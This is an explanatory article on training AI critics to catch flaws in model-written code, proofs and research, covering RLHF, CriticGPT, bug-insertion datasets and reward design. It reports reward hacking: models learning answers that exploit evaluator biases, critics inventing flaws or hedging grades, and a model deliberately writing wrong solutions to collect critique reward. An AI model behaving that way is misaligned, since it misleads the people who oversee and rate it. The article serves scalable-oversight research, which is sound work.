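# Training AI critics to find flaws in model-written code, arguments and research

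## What an AI critic does and why evaluators need one

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and describes the flaws it finds. The work may be a program, a proof, a research paper or an answer to a question, and another language model, the *author model*, has usually written it. The critique goes to an *evaluator*, the person responsible for judging the work, such as a contractor who rates chatbot answers or an engineer who decides whether a change goes into a product. A critic is useful when it helps the evaluator notice an error they would otherwise have missed.

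### How human ratings come to reward hidden flaws

Missed errors matter most when developers train models on people's ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The author model writes several answers to the same request, and evaluators compare or score them. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rating a person would give. The author model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the author model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

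Correctness affects this loop only through the evaluator's judgment, because a rating records what the evaluator believed about an answer after reading it. While evaluators can spot the flaws, flawed answers get low ratings and become rarer. A flaw that nobody notices doesn't lower the rating and may even raise it. For example, one program might handle a rare case properly in twenty lines, while another ignores the case and reads more cleanly at eight. An evaluator who never thinks of the rare case will prefer the shorter program. The reward model learns that preference, and training makes the author model more likely to leave the case out next time.

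A model can mislead evaluators without intending to deceive them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warned that a system trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might "maintain fraudulent appearances". It treated this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) applied the point to written answers. If evaluators do not check carefully, a model can learn to produce solutions that look good but are systematically flawed in ways that exploit human biases. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler, which made the raters' job harder.

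Developers can do without human ratings when a program can test the answer. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that an incomplete checker may accept outputs that fail the intended task.

### One function, worked through

A short piece of code shows what is at stake. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set programmers a security exercise: write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but never opens anything outside the directory `/safedir`. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, put the same exercise to GPT-4 and gave the answer to CriticGPT, a critic that they had trained at OpenAI. Reduced to its working lines, with shorter names, GPT-4's function runs like this:

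```python
def get_file(path):
    safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    target = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not target.startswith(safe):
        raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
    return open(target, "r")
```

The call to `abspath()` turns the user's input into a full path from the root of the disk. According to the Python documentation's *os.path* page, this is equivalent on most platforms to running `normpath()` on the complete path, and `normpath()` collapses any `..` ("go up one directory"). The function then checks whether the result starts with the characters `/safedir`. Five inputs show what happens.

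| Path the user supplies | Path after `abspath()` | Starts with `/safedir`? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | unchanged | yes | opens, rightly |
| `/etc/passwd` | unchanged | no | refuses, rightly |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | no | refuses, rightly |
| `/safedir_evil/report.txt` | unchanged | yes | opens, wrongly |
| `/safedir/link`, a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd` | unchanged | yes | opens, wrongly |

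The function compares text rather than directories, so it accepts any path whose first eight characters are `/safedir`, including neighbouring directories such as `/safedir_evil` and `/safedir_backup`. Requiring a slash after the name would fix this, but typing `"/safedir/"` in the first line would not be enough, because `abspath()` strips the trailing slash before the comparison. The symbolic link (a file that points to another location) gets through because `abspath()` does not follow links, although a separate function, `realpath()`, does.

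An evaluator who tries only the first three inputs will call the function correct, and it would also pass an automatic test suite built from those three. Experienced programmers do write this bug. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a page in the manual of its code-scanning tool, describes the same error in Java. OSV's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists 39 releases of a Python package, PyMdown Extensions, in which a check on the directory `docs` also let through files from `docs_internal`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026), a code change had replaced the package's proper directory check with a plain prefix comparison.

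In a study by Perry and colleagues, people accepted the flaw from an AI assistant. The assistant, an OpenAI model from 2022 or earlier, often wrote code that checked only that the path began with `/safedir`. Of the 33 participants with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution to this exercise, compared with 29% of the 14 without it. The groups were small, so the gap is weak evidence. The participants' trust ratings matter more for RLHF, because training on them would have rewarded the insecure code. On this exercise, users with insecure solutions gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, and users with secure solutions gave it 1.5.

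CriticGPT attached a comment to the line with `startswith()`. It called the check insecure, explained that "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly", and recommended `os.path.commonpath()` or a more robust method. The critique is good because it points to one line and names two concrete attacks, but its suggested fix is weaker. `commonpath()` compares whole directory names, so it blocks `/safedir_evil`, but it does not resolve symlinks. Code with only that change would still be vulnerable to the symlink attack, so an evaluator has to read even a correct critique with some care.

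A *false critique* reports a flaw that does not exist. In code, researchers also call it a hallucinated bug. A plausible example for this function is "An attacker can escape the directory with `/safedir/../etc/passwd`." The claim describes a textbook attack and sounds expert, but the third row of the table shows that it is wrong. An evaluator who does not know what `abspath()` does might well mark the code down for it.

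A *nitpick* is true but too minor to be worth the reader's time. For example, elsewhere in the same function, CriticGPT objected that opening files only in read mode ignores users who may want to write to them, and that printing error messages could expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues concede that the critic overstated how serious these points were.

Two numbers summarize how well a critic does:

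- *Recall* is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports.
- *Precision* is the share of the critic's reports that are real flaws.

If we count the sibling directory and the symbolic link as the function's only two flaws, CriticGPT's recall here was two out of two. It made four complaints, so its precision was one half if nitpicks count against it and higher if a complaint only has to be true. A precision figure means little unless readers know which of these conventions it follows. Recall is even harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the real flaws, which nobody has for ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues therefore used *reference flaws*, bugs they knew about beforehand, and asked raters whether a critique mentioned them.

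### The assumption underneath, and where it breaks

The method depends on reported flaws being much easier to check than to find, as in the file function. To find that flaw unaided, an evaluator must think of a neighbouring directory whose name begins the same way. Once the flaw is reported, they can check it by creating a directory called `/safedir_evil`, putting a file in it and seeing whether the function opens the file. Saunders and colleagues explicitly assume that checking is easier than finding, and illustrate this with bugs in code.

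Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the idea a more formal shape, borrowed from complexity theory. Let *H* stand for the human's verdict. On an easy question *q* the human can work out *H*(*q*) unaided. On a harder one a model proposes an answer *x* and the human checks it, giving *H*(*q*, *x*). If *x* may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to see, another model offers a criticism *y*, and the human judges with the criticism in hand. An acceptable answer is then one that survives every criticism:

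∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

In the example, *x* is the function, *y* is the path `/safedir_evil/report.txt`, and *H* consists of running the function on the path. In the idealized theory, a judge of fixed ability can settle a larger class of questions with a critic than by checking answers alone. Irving and colleagues are clear that this is an analogy. Practice falls short of the theory in at least two ways. The formula covers every possible *y*, while a real critic writes a handful of comments and may miss the flaw that matters. The formula also treats *H* as reliable once *y* is given, although a person can accept a false critique as easily as they overlooked a true flaw.

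The asymmetry also shrinks or vanishes for some kinds of work, because a flaw may not be confined to a single line or step. If a critic can report only that something is wrong somewhere, the evaluator has nothing to check. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can spread across many lines of a program and that they did not study such cases. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a similar problem with obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of small steps where both parties to a dispute know the conclusion is wrong but neither can say with confidence which step contains the mistake.

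Obscure claims are a different problem, because the critic points at one exact spot but the evaluator lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is right. McAleese and colleagues print a critique of an encryption program and state in the caption that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug, but not which. One comment is that the program throws away the tag that proves a message is genuine. Another is that it imports a cryptography library under the wrong name and risks a clash with an obsolete library. Perry and colleagues had independently treated a discarded tag as a security mistake, so the comment about the name is more suspect. Most readers would have to look things up to get that far. The paid reviewers in the CriticGPT study had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they too sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge of particular libraries.

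For some questions, judging the criticism may be no easier than judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change. Assessing it raises hard economic questions, which in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. They also point out that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Disputes like this, where the judge has only one side's word against the other's, led Irving and colleagues to propose debate, in which competing models attack each other's claims before a human judge.

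### From proposal to product

Three proposals in 2018 developed the idea of using AI to help people evaluate AI. Irving and colleagues published the first in May, and in October Christiano and colleagues proposed letting a human expert call on several copies of the current model while producing the training signal for the next one. In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described a chain of assistants in which each model helps the user evaluate its successor. In one of its examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another agent reviews whether the experiments were sound and the paper reports them accurately. Language models could not do this at the time. That year's experiments used images of handwritten digits and small algorithmic puzzles, and in the October paper a hand-coded program replaced the human.

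In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained critics on summaries of short texts, using critiques written by people as examples. They acknowledged that the task was not very hard for humans to judge. CriticGPT, two years later, critiqued code from real chatbot requests and learned from human ratings of its critiques, but its inputs were still short, self-contained snippets. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues described an agentic reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It searches the whole repository and runs code before it comments. As of October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, and her colleagues judged that older system unsuitable for deployment.

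### Better answers or better judgment

Throughout this history, people have wanted two things from a critique, which are easy to confuse because the same text can serve both. The first is a better answer, which the author model produces by revising its work in response to the critique. Researchers call this self-correction or refinement. The second is a better judgment by the human, which is known as scalable oversight. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described the goal as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

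For the file function, refinement would mean giving CriticGPT's comment to GPT-4 and getting back a version that compares directories properly. The user would have safer code, but the evaluator would have learned nothing and would give the next `startswith()` check full marks. Oversight would mean showing the comment to the evaluator, who would lower the rating of the original. The code itself would not change, and the gain would come later, when the reward model is trained on the lower rating and the author model is trained against that reward model.

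Saunders and colleagues tested critiques both for refining a model's answers and for helping evaluators judge them, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Refinement can even make oversight harder if it removes the flaws an evaluator would have caught and leaves the rest. A false critique may add only an unnecessary line of code during refinement, but it can lower an evaluator's rating of a correct answer. If the critic keeps making the same false complaint, the reward model will learn it as though it were a human preference.

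## Collecting flawed work to train and test a critic

Developers training a critic need flawed work and a way to tell whether a critique has found the flaw. The author model's everyday output makes poor training material in practice, even though it contains the errors that the critic will later have to catch.

Many everyday answers have no serious flaw, so they can't distinguish a good critic from a bad one, and flaws become rarer as models improve. Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in model-written summaries. The share of summaries in which people found nothing to criticize was under 15% for the worst models and over 30% for the best.

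A rater may not know about a flaw in an answer. If a critic complains only about the error messages in the `/safedir` function, a rater who has also missed the prefix bug has no reason to mark the critique down. McAleese and colleagues add that writing style sways raters' preferences. On low-rated answers taken straight from ChatGPT's training data, their raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

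A reference flaw helps with both problems, because the work certainly contains an error and the rater knows what it is.

### Misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues built their data set in three rounds. The task was to summarize one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. In the first round, contractors read a story, a Wikipedia article or a web page, wrote up to eight questions about it and answered each with a summary. This produced more than 6,000 questions with summaries, on over 2,000 passages. A model trained on these then wrote new summaries. In the second round, contractors rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques of their flaws, grading each flaw from minor to critical. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a contractor pointed out that the setting was a video game. In the third round, contractors judged critiques that a model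 had written, 8 to 16 for each summary, and could add a better one. The final training set contained 15,277 critiques written by people and 41,724 judgments of critiques written by models.

Contractors had to name at least one flaw in any summary they rated below 7. If they named none, the summary was labeled flawless, even if they had missed a flaw.

For a firmer test, contractors also wrote summaries that were clearly wrong but whose errors took a long time to find. A summary might contradict a detail buried in the text or leave out something important that was easy to overlook. Each writer recorded the intended flaw. Other contractors found it 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they could see a model's critiques. Without the writer's record, nobody could have told whether the critiques helped people notice real flaws or just made them more willing to accept bad complaints.

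### Tampering with code

CriticGPT's developers made this kind of deliberate error their main source of training data. They called the procedure tampering:

1. A contractor takes an answer from ChatGPT that consists mostly of Python and edits a subtle bug into it.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that at least one of the three critiques misses the bug.
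4. The contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth is a "gold critique" made from the contractor's own description. For each inserted bug, the contractor also rates from 1 to 7 whether each critique mentions it.

For instance, a contractor could start from a correct version of the `/safedir` function, swap in `startswith()`, and note that the function now accepts files in `/safedir_evil`. A critique has found this reference flaw if it mentions neighbouring directories, but not if it covers only error messages. The rankings then train the critic's reward model.

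McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. They replaced the critic in step 3 twice during the project, so that contractors had to keep finding bugs that a newer model would miss. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that tampering left no obvious traces. Small classifiers struggled, though larger ones did better. A weakness of step 4 is that contractors judged their own work. They tended to rate their gold critiques higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was better.

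Two findings support the method. Raters agreed with each other more often about whether a critique mentioned the reference flaw than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Their overall preferences between critiques were also more consistent when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description.

The other finding comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributed. Critics trained only on unaltered code were much worse at catching both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model. That is plausible, but removing the tampered code also removes most of the code known to be buggy, and the ablation can't separate the two effects. GPT-4 did the scoring here instead of human raters, and the paper gives no figures for the size of the drop.

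### How inserted bugs differ from natural ones

A drawback of tampering is that people choose the bugs. To see how much this mattered, McAleese and colleagues kept a second test set of *human-detected bugs*, taken from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than these and harder for people to find.

Because of this mismatch, the version of CriticGPT without an added search procedure learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. As a result, relative to ChatGPT, it did better on inserted bugs than on human-detected ones. Some of the skill still carried over, as the critic had higher precision and recall on human-detected bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

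Human-detected bugs are not a fair sample of natural errors either, because the set includes only bugs that a person had already caught. Neither set contains many of the errors that matter most for RLHF, which are those the author model makes by itself and nobody notices.

Later work can catch some of these errors by running tests, which detect errors whether or not a person would have. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) collected several faulty programs for each programming task. In one set, annotators had made one to four small edits to a correct solution. In others, a model had tried the task and failed the tests. GPT-5.2, shown the task and the faulty program, repaired 67.7% of the human-inserted bugs but only 17.3% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Part of this gap probably arises because an inserted bug is in an otherwise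 correct program, while a model that has misread the task may get several things wrong at once.

Hardware code shows a similar pattern. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked twelve models to judge chip designs written in Verilog. On the same 42 designs, the models missed bugs written by language models 28 times out of 504, and bugs made by mechanically changing a single operator 9 times out of 504. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right.

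Inserted bugs were harder to find than natural ones in the CriticGPT study but easier in the two later studies. I think this is mainly because the studies selected bugs differently. In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues told contractors to keep inserted bugs that a critic sometimes missed, and compared them with natural bugs that a person had already found. The later studies, by Choi and colleagues and by Mahmud, did not filter inserted bugs this way, and tests had identified their natural bugs.

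Tests, too, can mislabel correct work as flawed. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy designs that were equivalent to the correct version and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Until they were removed, these six made up half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to have missed.

### Flaws written by models

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs, hoping the bugs would be closer to the mistakes models usually make. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a 2025 paper on training agents to repair code, found that simply asking a model for bugs led to superficial one-line bugs.

 

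In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) collected bugs that a coding agent made by accident, which were more varied than bugs inserted on purpose. They told the agent to add a feature to an existing codebase and saved the result whenever the new code broke an existing test. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of these accidental bugs, compared with 54.6% of the bugs that the same kind of agent had inserted on purpose. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, while the weaker GPT-4o fixed fewer of the deliberate bugs. The accidental bugs also made better training data for repair agents. Their mix of types resembled that of real bugs, but they were spread over more files, an average of 4.2 compared with 1.2 for real bugs in a standard benchmark.

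Another approach trains the bug-writer against the model that has to find the bugs. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, applied this to claims that a source document does not support. A generator and a detector start from the same base model, and the detector first trains on a set of examples labelled by people. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The generator reads a question and a document and writes a false or unsupported answer.
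2. The detector judges the answer ten times. If *p* is the share of attempts that catch the error, the generator's reward is 1 − *p*, except that it gets nothing when *p* is 0.
3. After the generator has trained on this reward, it writes a new batch of errors. The detector trains on these, mixed with an equal share of faithful answers.
4. The improved detector becomes the generator's next opponent.

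The exception in step 2 steers the generator towards errors that are hard but possible to catch, but it does not guarantee that the errors are real. The generator can also get past the detector by writing a correct answer, which is then wrongly labelled as false in the training data. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the reward only if the text left out the known correct answer or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. They also penalized refusals and empty replies. In a hand check of ten samples, nine were real errors with these safeguards, compared with none without the checks on the answer's content.

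Letting the generator improve also helped the detector. On a benchmark of eleven detection tasks, the detector's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With a frozen generator and the same amount of training, it reached 83.3 and then fell to 73.6, because the detector had stopped learning anything useful from the same kinds of errors. The method is limited, though, because its safeguards need questions with known answers and its detector is rewarded for a correct verdict rather than a correct explanation.

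*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to check that an error in mathematical reasoning is real. A "sneaky generator" rewrites one correct step of a solution, and a solver model then tries to finish the problem several times from each version. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. Training on these steps raised the critic's accuracy on one benchmark from 70.8% to 77.7%. The rule is strict, but it tests whether a step prevents a particular solver from succeeding, which is only indirect evidence that the step is wrong.

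Generators can drift towards strange errors when nothing rewards realism. Choi and colleagues trained one model to both write and fix bugs, and found that the bugs it wrote became difficult but unrealistic. They corrected this with a pool of 900 reference bugs from people and models. The model earned extra reward for writing bugs that resembled the reference bugs, and it also trained on fixing the reference bugs themselves. The share of test bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, and as few as 50 reference bugs helped.

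Realistic errors are not enough by themselves. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model on inserted arithmetic errors did not teach it to correct itself, even though those errors covered nearly all the mistakes it made naturally. The experiment tested self-correction rather than criticism of another model's work, but it suggests that a data set should not be judged only by how closely its errors resemble real ones.

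Developers don't need to insert errors when they have an answer key. *Critique to Verify* (2025) saved the solutions a model produced while learning to solve problems. A small model then compared each solution with a known correct one and wrote a critique, which kept the cost low.

### Flaws in research papers

Research papers have no test suite, but authors sometimes announce their own mistakes. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, began with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of critical errors. Many withdrawal notes said little more than that the paper contained mistakes, and a language model used to screen them classified only 2,190 as naming the error. The researchers then read these cases and removed unsuitable ones, including those where no reader could detect the error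 from the manuscript, such as a bug in unpublished code. That left 1,225 papers, about half of them in mathematics.

Each note gives a reference flaw, but not a complete list. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that many withdrawn preprints never went through peer review and may contain other errors. A critic that reports one of these errors would be right, but an automatic comparison with the author's note would count the report as a miss.

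Formal retractions are a worse label for scientific error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) matched 12,651 retracted papers to a large research corpus and found that only 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results. Others cited fake or manipulated peer review, doctored images or plagiarism. A paper retracted for plagiarism may contain no scientific error.

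Xi and colleagues inserted errors instead. A model listed the main claims of a machine learning paper, then altered the text to undermine one of them. Further checks discarded errors that were too easy to find, including any that the same model could find when it read the altered paper afresh. The whole process kept 5% of the 9,154 errors written by GPT-5 and 32% of the 4,025 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final set has 713 altered papers. In a sample of 59 errors from each model, people judged 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's to be valid. The rest mostly restated assumptions or limitations that the paper already had. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also grades inserted errors by how much damage they do, using a map of each paper's contents.

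The filter discards every error that one model can find, which leaves only errors that the model tends to miss, so its score on the set will understate its ability. Tampering has the same side effect. Using two models to insert the errors, as Xi and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

### Choosing a source

| Source of flaws | Realism | Certainty of the label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday output that people have reviewed | High, but limited to flaws that people notice | Good for reported flaws, poor for work marked flawless | High: a person must read everything |
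| Human tampering | Moderate: real model output, but a person picks the error | High for the inserted flaw | High: months of skilled work for CriticGPT |
| Mechanical changes to code | Low | High, if the tests are sound | Very low |
| Errors that models insert on purpose | Varies, and drifts without real examples | Moderate to high, depending on the checks | Low per attempt, but filters may discard most |
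| Models' own failures, caught by tests or an answer key | High | High, if the tests or key are sound | Low |
| Withdrawn papers | High | Moderate: authors admit the error but often describe it vaguely | Moderate: free papers, slow screening |

For code with good tests, a model's own failures are the most cost-effective source of flaws, so there is little reason to pay people to insert bugs. Automatic insertion is also becoming less expensive: *BugGen* (2025) reports a system for hardware code that produced 17.7 usable bugs an hour unattended. Tampering remains useful for long, open-ended work that no program can check, and McAleese and colleagues chose it with such work in mind. Even there, developers should hold back some naturally occurring flaws for testing, because a critic's score on inserted flaws may be a poor measure of how well it finds the errors it will meet in use. They also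 need sound work in both training and testing, because a critic that sees only flawed work can score well by objecting to everything.

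## Choosing what the critic is rewarded for

Once developers have flawed work for a critic to read, they need to decide which of its critiques to reinforce. The true report about `/safedir_evil` and the false warning about `/safedir/../etc/passwd` both correctly conclude that the `/safedir` function is insecure. Only the first gives a real reason, so a useful reward has to score it higher.

Every reward that developers have tried leaves the critic some way to score well without finding the real flaw. Most newer rewards fix a loophole in an older reward but introduce a smaller one.

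### Imitating human critiques

The simplest method has no reward. People write critiques, and the critic learns to reproduce them. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic of summaries this way. If *q* is the question, *a* the answer and *c* the critique that a person wrote, training adjusts the model to reduce

−log *P*(*c* | *q*, *a*)

which is small when the model gives the person's critique a high probability.

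The same model also learned to write and revise summaries, and to judge whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. Because one model did all these jobs, the critic should have any information the summary writer had about mistakes in the summary. The two judging tasks have yes-or-no answers, so the model's probability of "yes" serves as a score. These scores were useful because the critic had to criticize every summary it received, even a perfect one. The score for the summary could be used to decide whether to request a critique, and the score for the critique could be used to filter out bad ones afterwards.

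A critic trained to imitate human critiques learns what they usually say. Security reviews often warn about `..` in file paths, so the critic may well give that warning whether or not it applies to the code under review. Imitation also keeps the critic close to its human examples. Saunders and colleagues thought their model was unlikely to write a critique that none of their contractors would have written. People judged its critiques helpful more often than those of general-purpose models, but much less often than critiques written by people.

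Imitation is still a good first step before reinforcement learning. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by having small models imitate 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5. Without this step, the models often failed to end a critique with a clear verdict, so there was nothing to reward.

### Asking people which critique is better

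CriticGPT learned from contractors' comparisons of critiques, mostly critiques of code that the contractors had tampered with. McAleese and colleagues followed the RLHF method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Models wrote several critiques of each answer, contractors rated them, and a reward model learned to predict the overall ranking. PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusted the critic in small steps to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

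Contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7: whether it pointed out the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall relative to the others. The reward model was trained only on the overall rating. The critic therefore learned to maximize a predicted overall rating, *r*(*q*, *a*, *c*), and a false critique reduced its reward only if a contractor noticed the error and lowered that rating. The instructions did tell contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques.

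To estimate how much this training helped, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and compared them with ChatGPT-style models of the same sizes. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model with only ChatGPT's usual training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. (Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) They call the extrapolation naive, and it covers only inserted bugs.

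A critic can exploit this reward by making claims that contractors may lack the knowledge to check, such as the false warning about `..`. Reference flaws don't help contractors judge these extra claims. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but McAleese and colleagues call its rate of invented bugs and nitpicks "still quite high".

### Turning human critiques into a checklist

An overall rating also leaves out most of what a person knows about the work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept more of it in *EnGRICH*. Their critic reads two answers to the same question, writes a comparison and picks the better answer. They had 60,000 answer pairs with a known preference, but human critiques for only 12,000 of them.

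An outside language model first turned human critiques into rubrics, which are lists of points that a sound critique should make. A helper model learned to write such rubrics itself, so that it could supply them for the other 48,000 pairs. A second helper then compared the critic's text with the rubric and labelled each point as matched, missing or misstated. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with each label, the quality of the critique is

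*Q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A misstated point lowers the quality score more than an omitted one. Suppose a rubric has five points, and the critique gets three right, omits one and misstates one. Its quality is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critique had omitted the misstated point too, its quality would have been 6/8, or 0.75.

The critic's reward is 1 + λ*Q* if it picks the right answer, 0 if it picks the wrong one, and −1 if its reply is badly formatted. *Q* is the rubric score, and λ sets its weight. Li and colleagues gave no rubric credit for a wrong pick because a critic might otherwise learn to earn points by listing plausible observations while ignoring the conclusion.

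Li and colleagues tested the critic on seven benchmarks that test whether it picks the better answer. With a small Qwen model, the average score was 62.9 before training, 65.9 after training on correct picks alone and 69.2 with the full method. Imitating the 12,000 human critiques lowered the score to 61.4, although it helped a larger Gemma model. The rubric also improved the critiques. When they removed the rubric score from the Gemma model's reward, the share of correct picks with an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26%. They judged reliability by having GPT-5.5 compare the critiques with human ones.

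The formula has a loophole, though, because *e* counts only misstatements of points on the rubric. A critic could name `/safedir_evil`, which the rubric asks for, and add the false warning about `..` without being penalized.

### Agreeing with a known verdict

Developers can do without ratings of critiques if they already know whether the work is correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this approach to train a *verifier*, a critic that also grades the work, for mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and ended with its own grade. With *s* for the expert's grade and *s′* for the verifier's,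 the reward was

*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|

multiplied by a format term, which is 0 if the analysis or the grade is missing and 1 otherwise.

This formula doesn't depend on which flaws the analysis reports. If a proof is worthless and the verifier grades it 0 for an invented reason, the reward is 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the maximum. Reinforcement learning makes the whole rewarded output more likely, including the invented reason. The two critiques of the `/safedir` function would earn the same reward because both call the function insecure.

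Hedging is another way to exploit the formula. If the three grades were equally common, a verifier that always answered 0.5 would get an average reward of 2/3 without reading any proofs. Always answering 0, or always answering 1, would get only 1/2.

Luck matters even more when the verdict is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues gave their critic 0.7 for a correct verdict on a solution to a mathematics problem and 0 for an incorrect one. They point out that a model rarely reaches the correct answer to a hard problem by faulty reasoning, but a critic that guesses blindly whether a solution is correct will be right half the time. If most solutions in the training data are wrong, the critic can be right more often than that by calling every solution wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore kept one right and one wrong solution for each question, and dropped questions where the model's attempts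 were all right or all wrong. When they selected solutions at random instead, the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter critic fell from 78.6% to 74.9%.

Yang and colleagues also saw another form of cheating. In one experiment, the same model wrote the solutions and critiqued them, but only the critiques earned rewards. The model appeared to write wrong solutions deliberately, since these are easy to produce, and then earned the reward by labelling them all wrong. Using a fixed set of solutions written in advance prevented this. When they rewarded correct solutions too, newly written solutions worked better than the fixed set.

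### Checking that the reported flaws exist

Shao and colleagues dealt with invented flaws through *meta-verification*, a check on whether the flaws in an analysis exist and justify its grade. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a first verifier with the score reward.
2. Experts read its analyses and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality.
3. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the experts' quality grades.
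4. They continued training the verifier with the meta-verifier's score as an extra factor in the reward.

The new reward was

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

For a worthless proof, with an expert grade of 0 and a correctly formatted analysis, it works out as follows:

| What the verifier does | Its grade | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
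| Names the real gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves the proof | 1 | 0 | any | 0 |

Multiplying the terms matters. If the developers had averaged *R*<sub>score</sub> and *R*<sub>meta</sub>, the invented flaw would still have earned 0.5.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had evidently been supporting some correct grades with flawed analyses, which measuring accuracy alone could not have revealed. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the result. Some of the gain could come from the verifier learning what this meta-verifier scores highly, without its analyses getting better. A new round of expert grading would be a stronger test.

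The meta-verifier was also trained with a score reward, so its written comments could also contain made-up objections. These would do less harm, since only its score enters the verifier's reward. Shao and colleagues also note that the meta-verifier's task, reviewing reported flaws, is easier than finding them and that models learn it from fewer examples.

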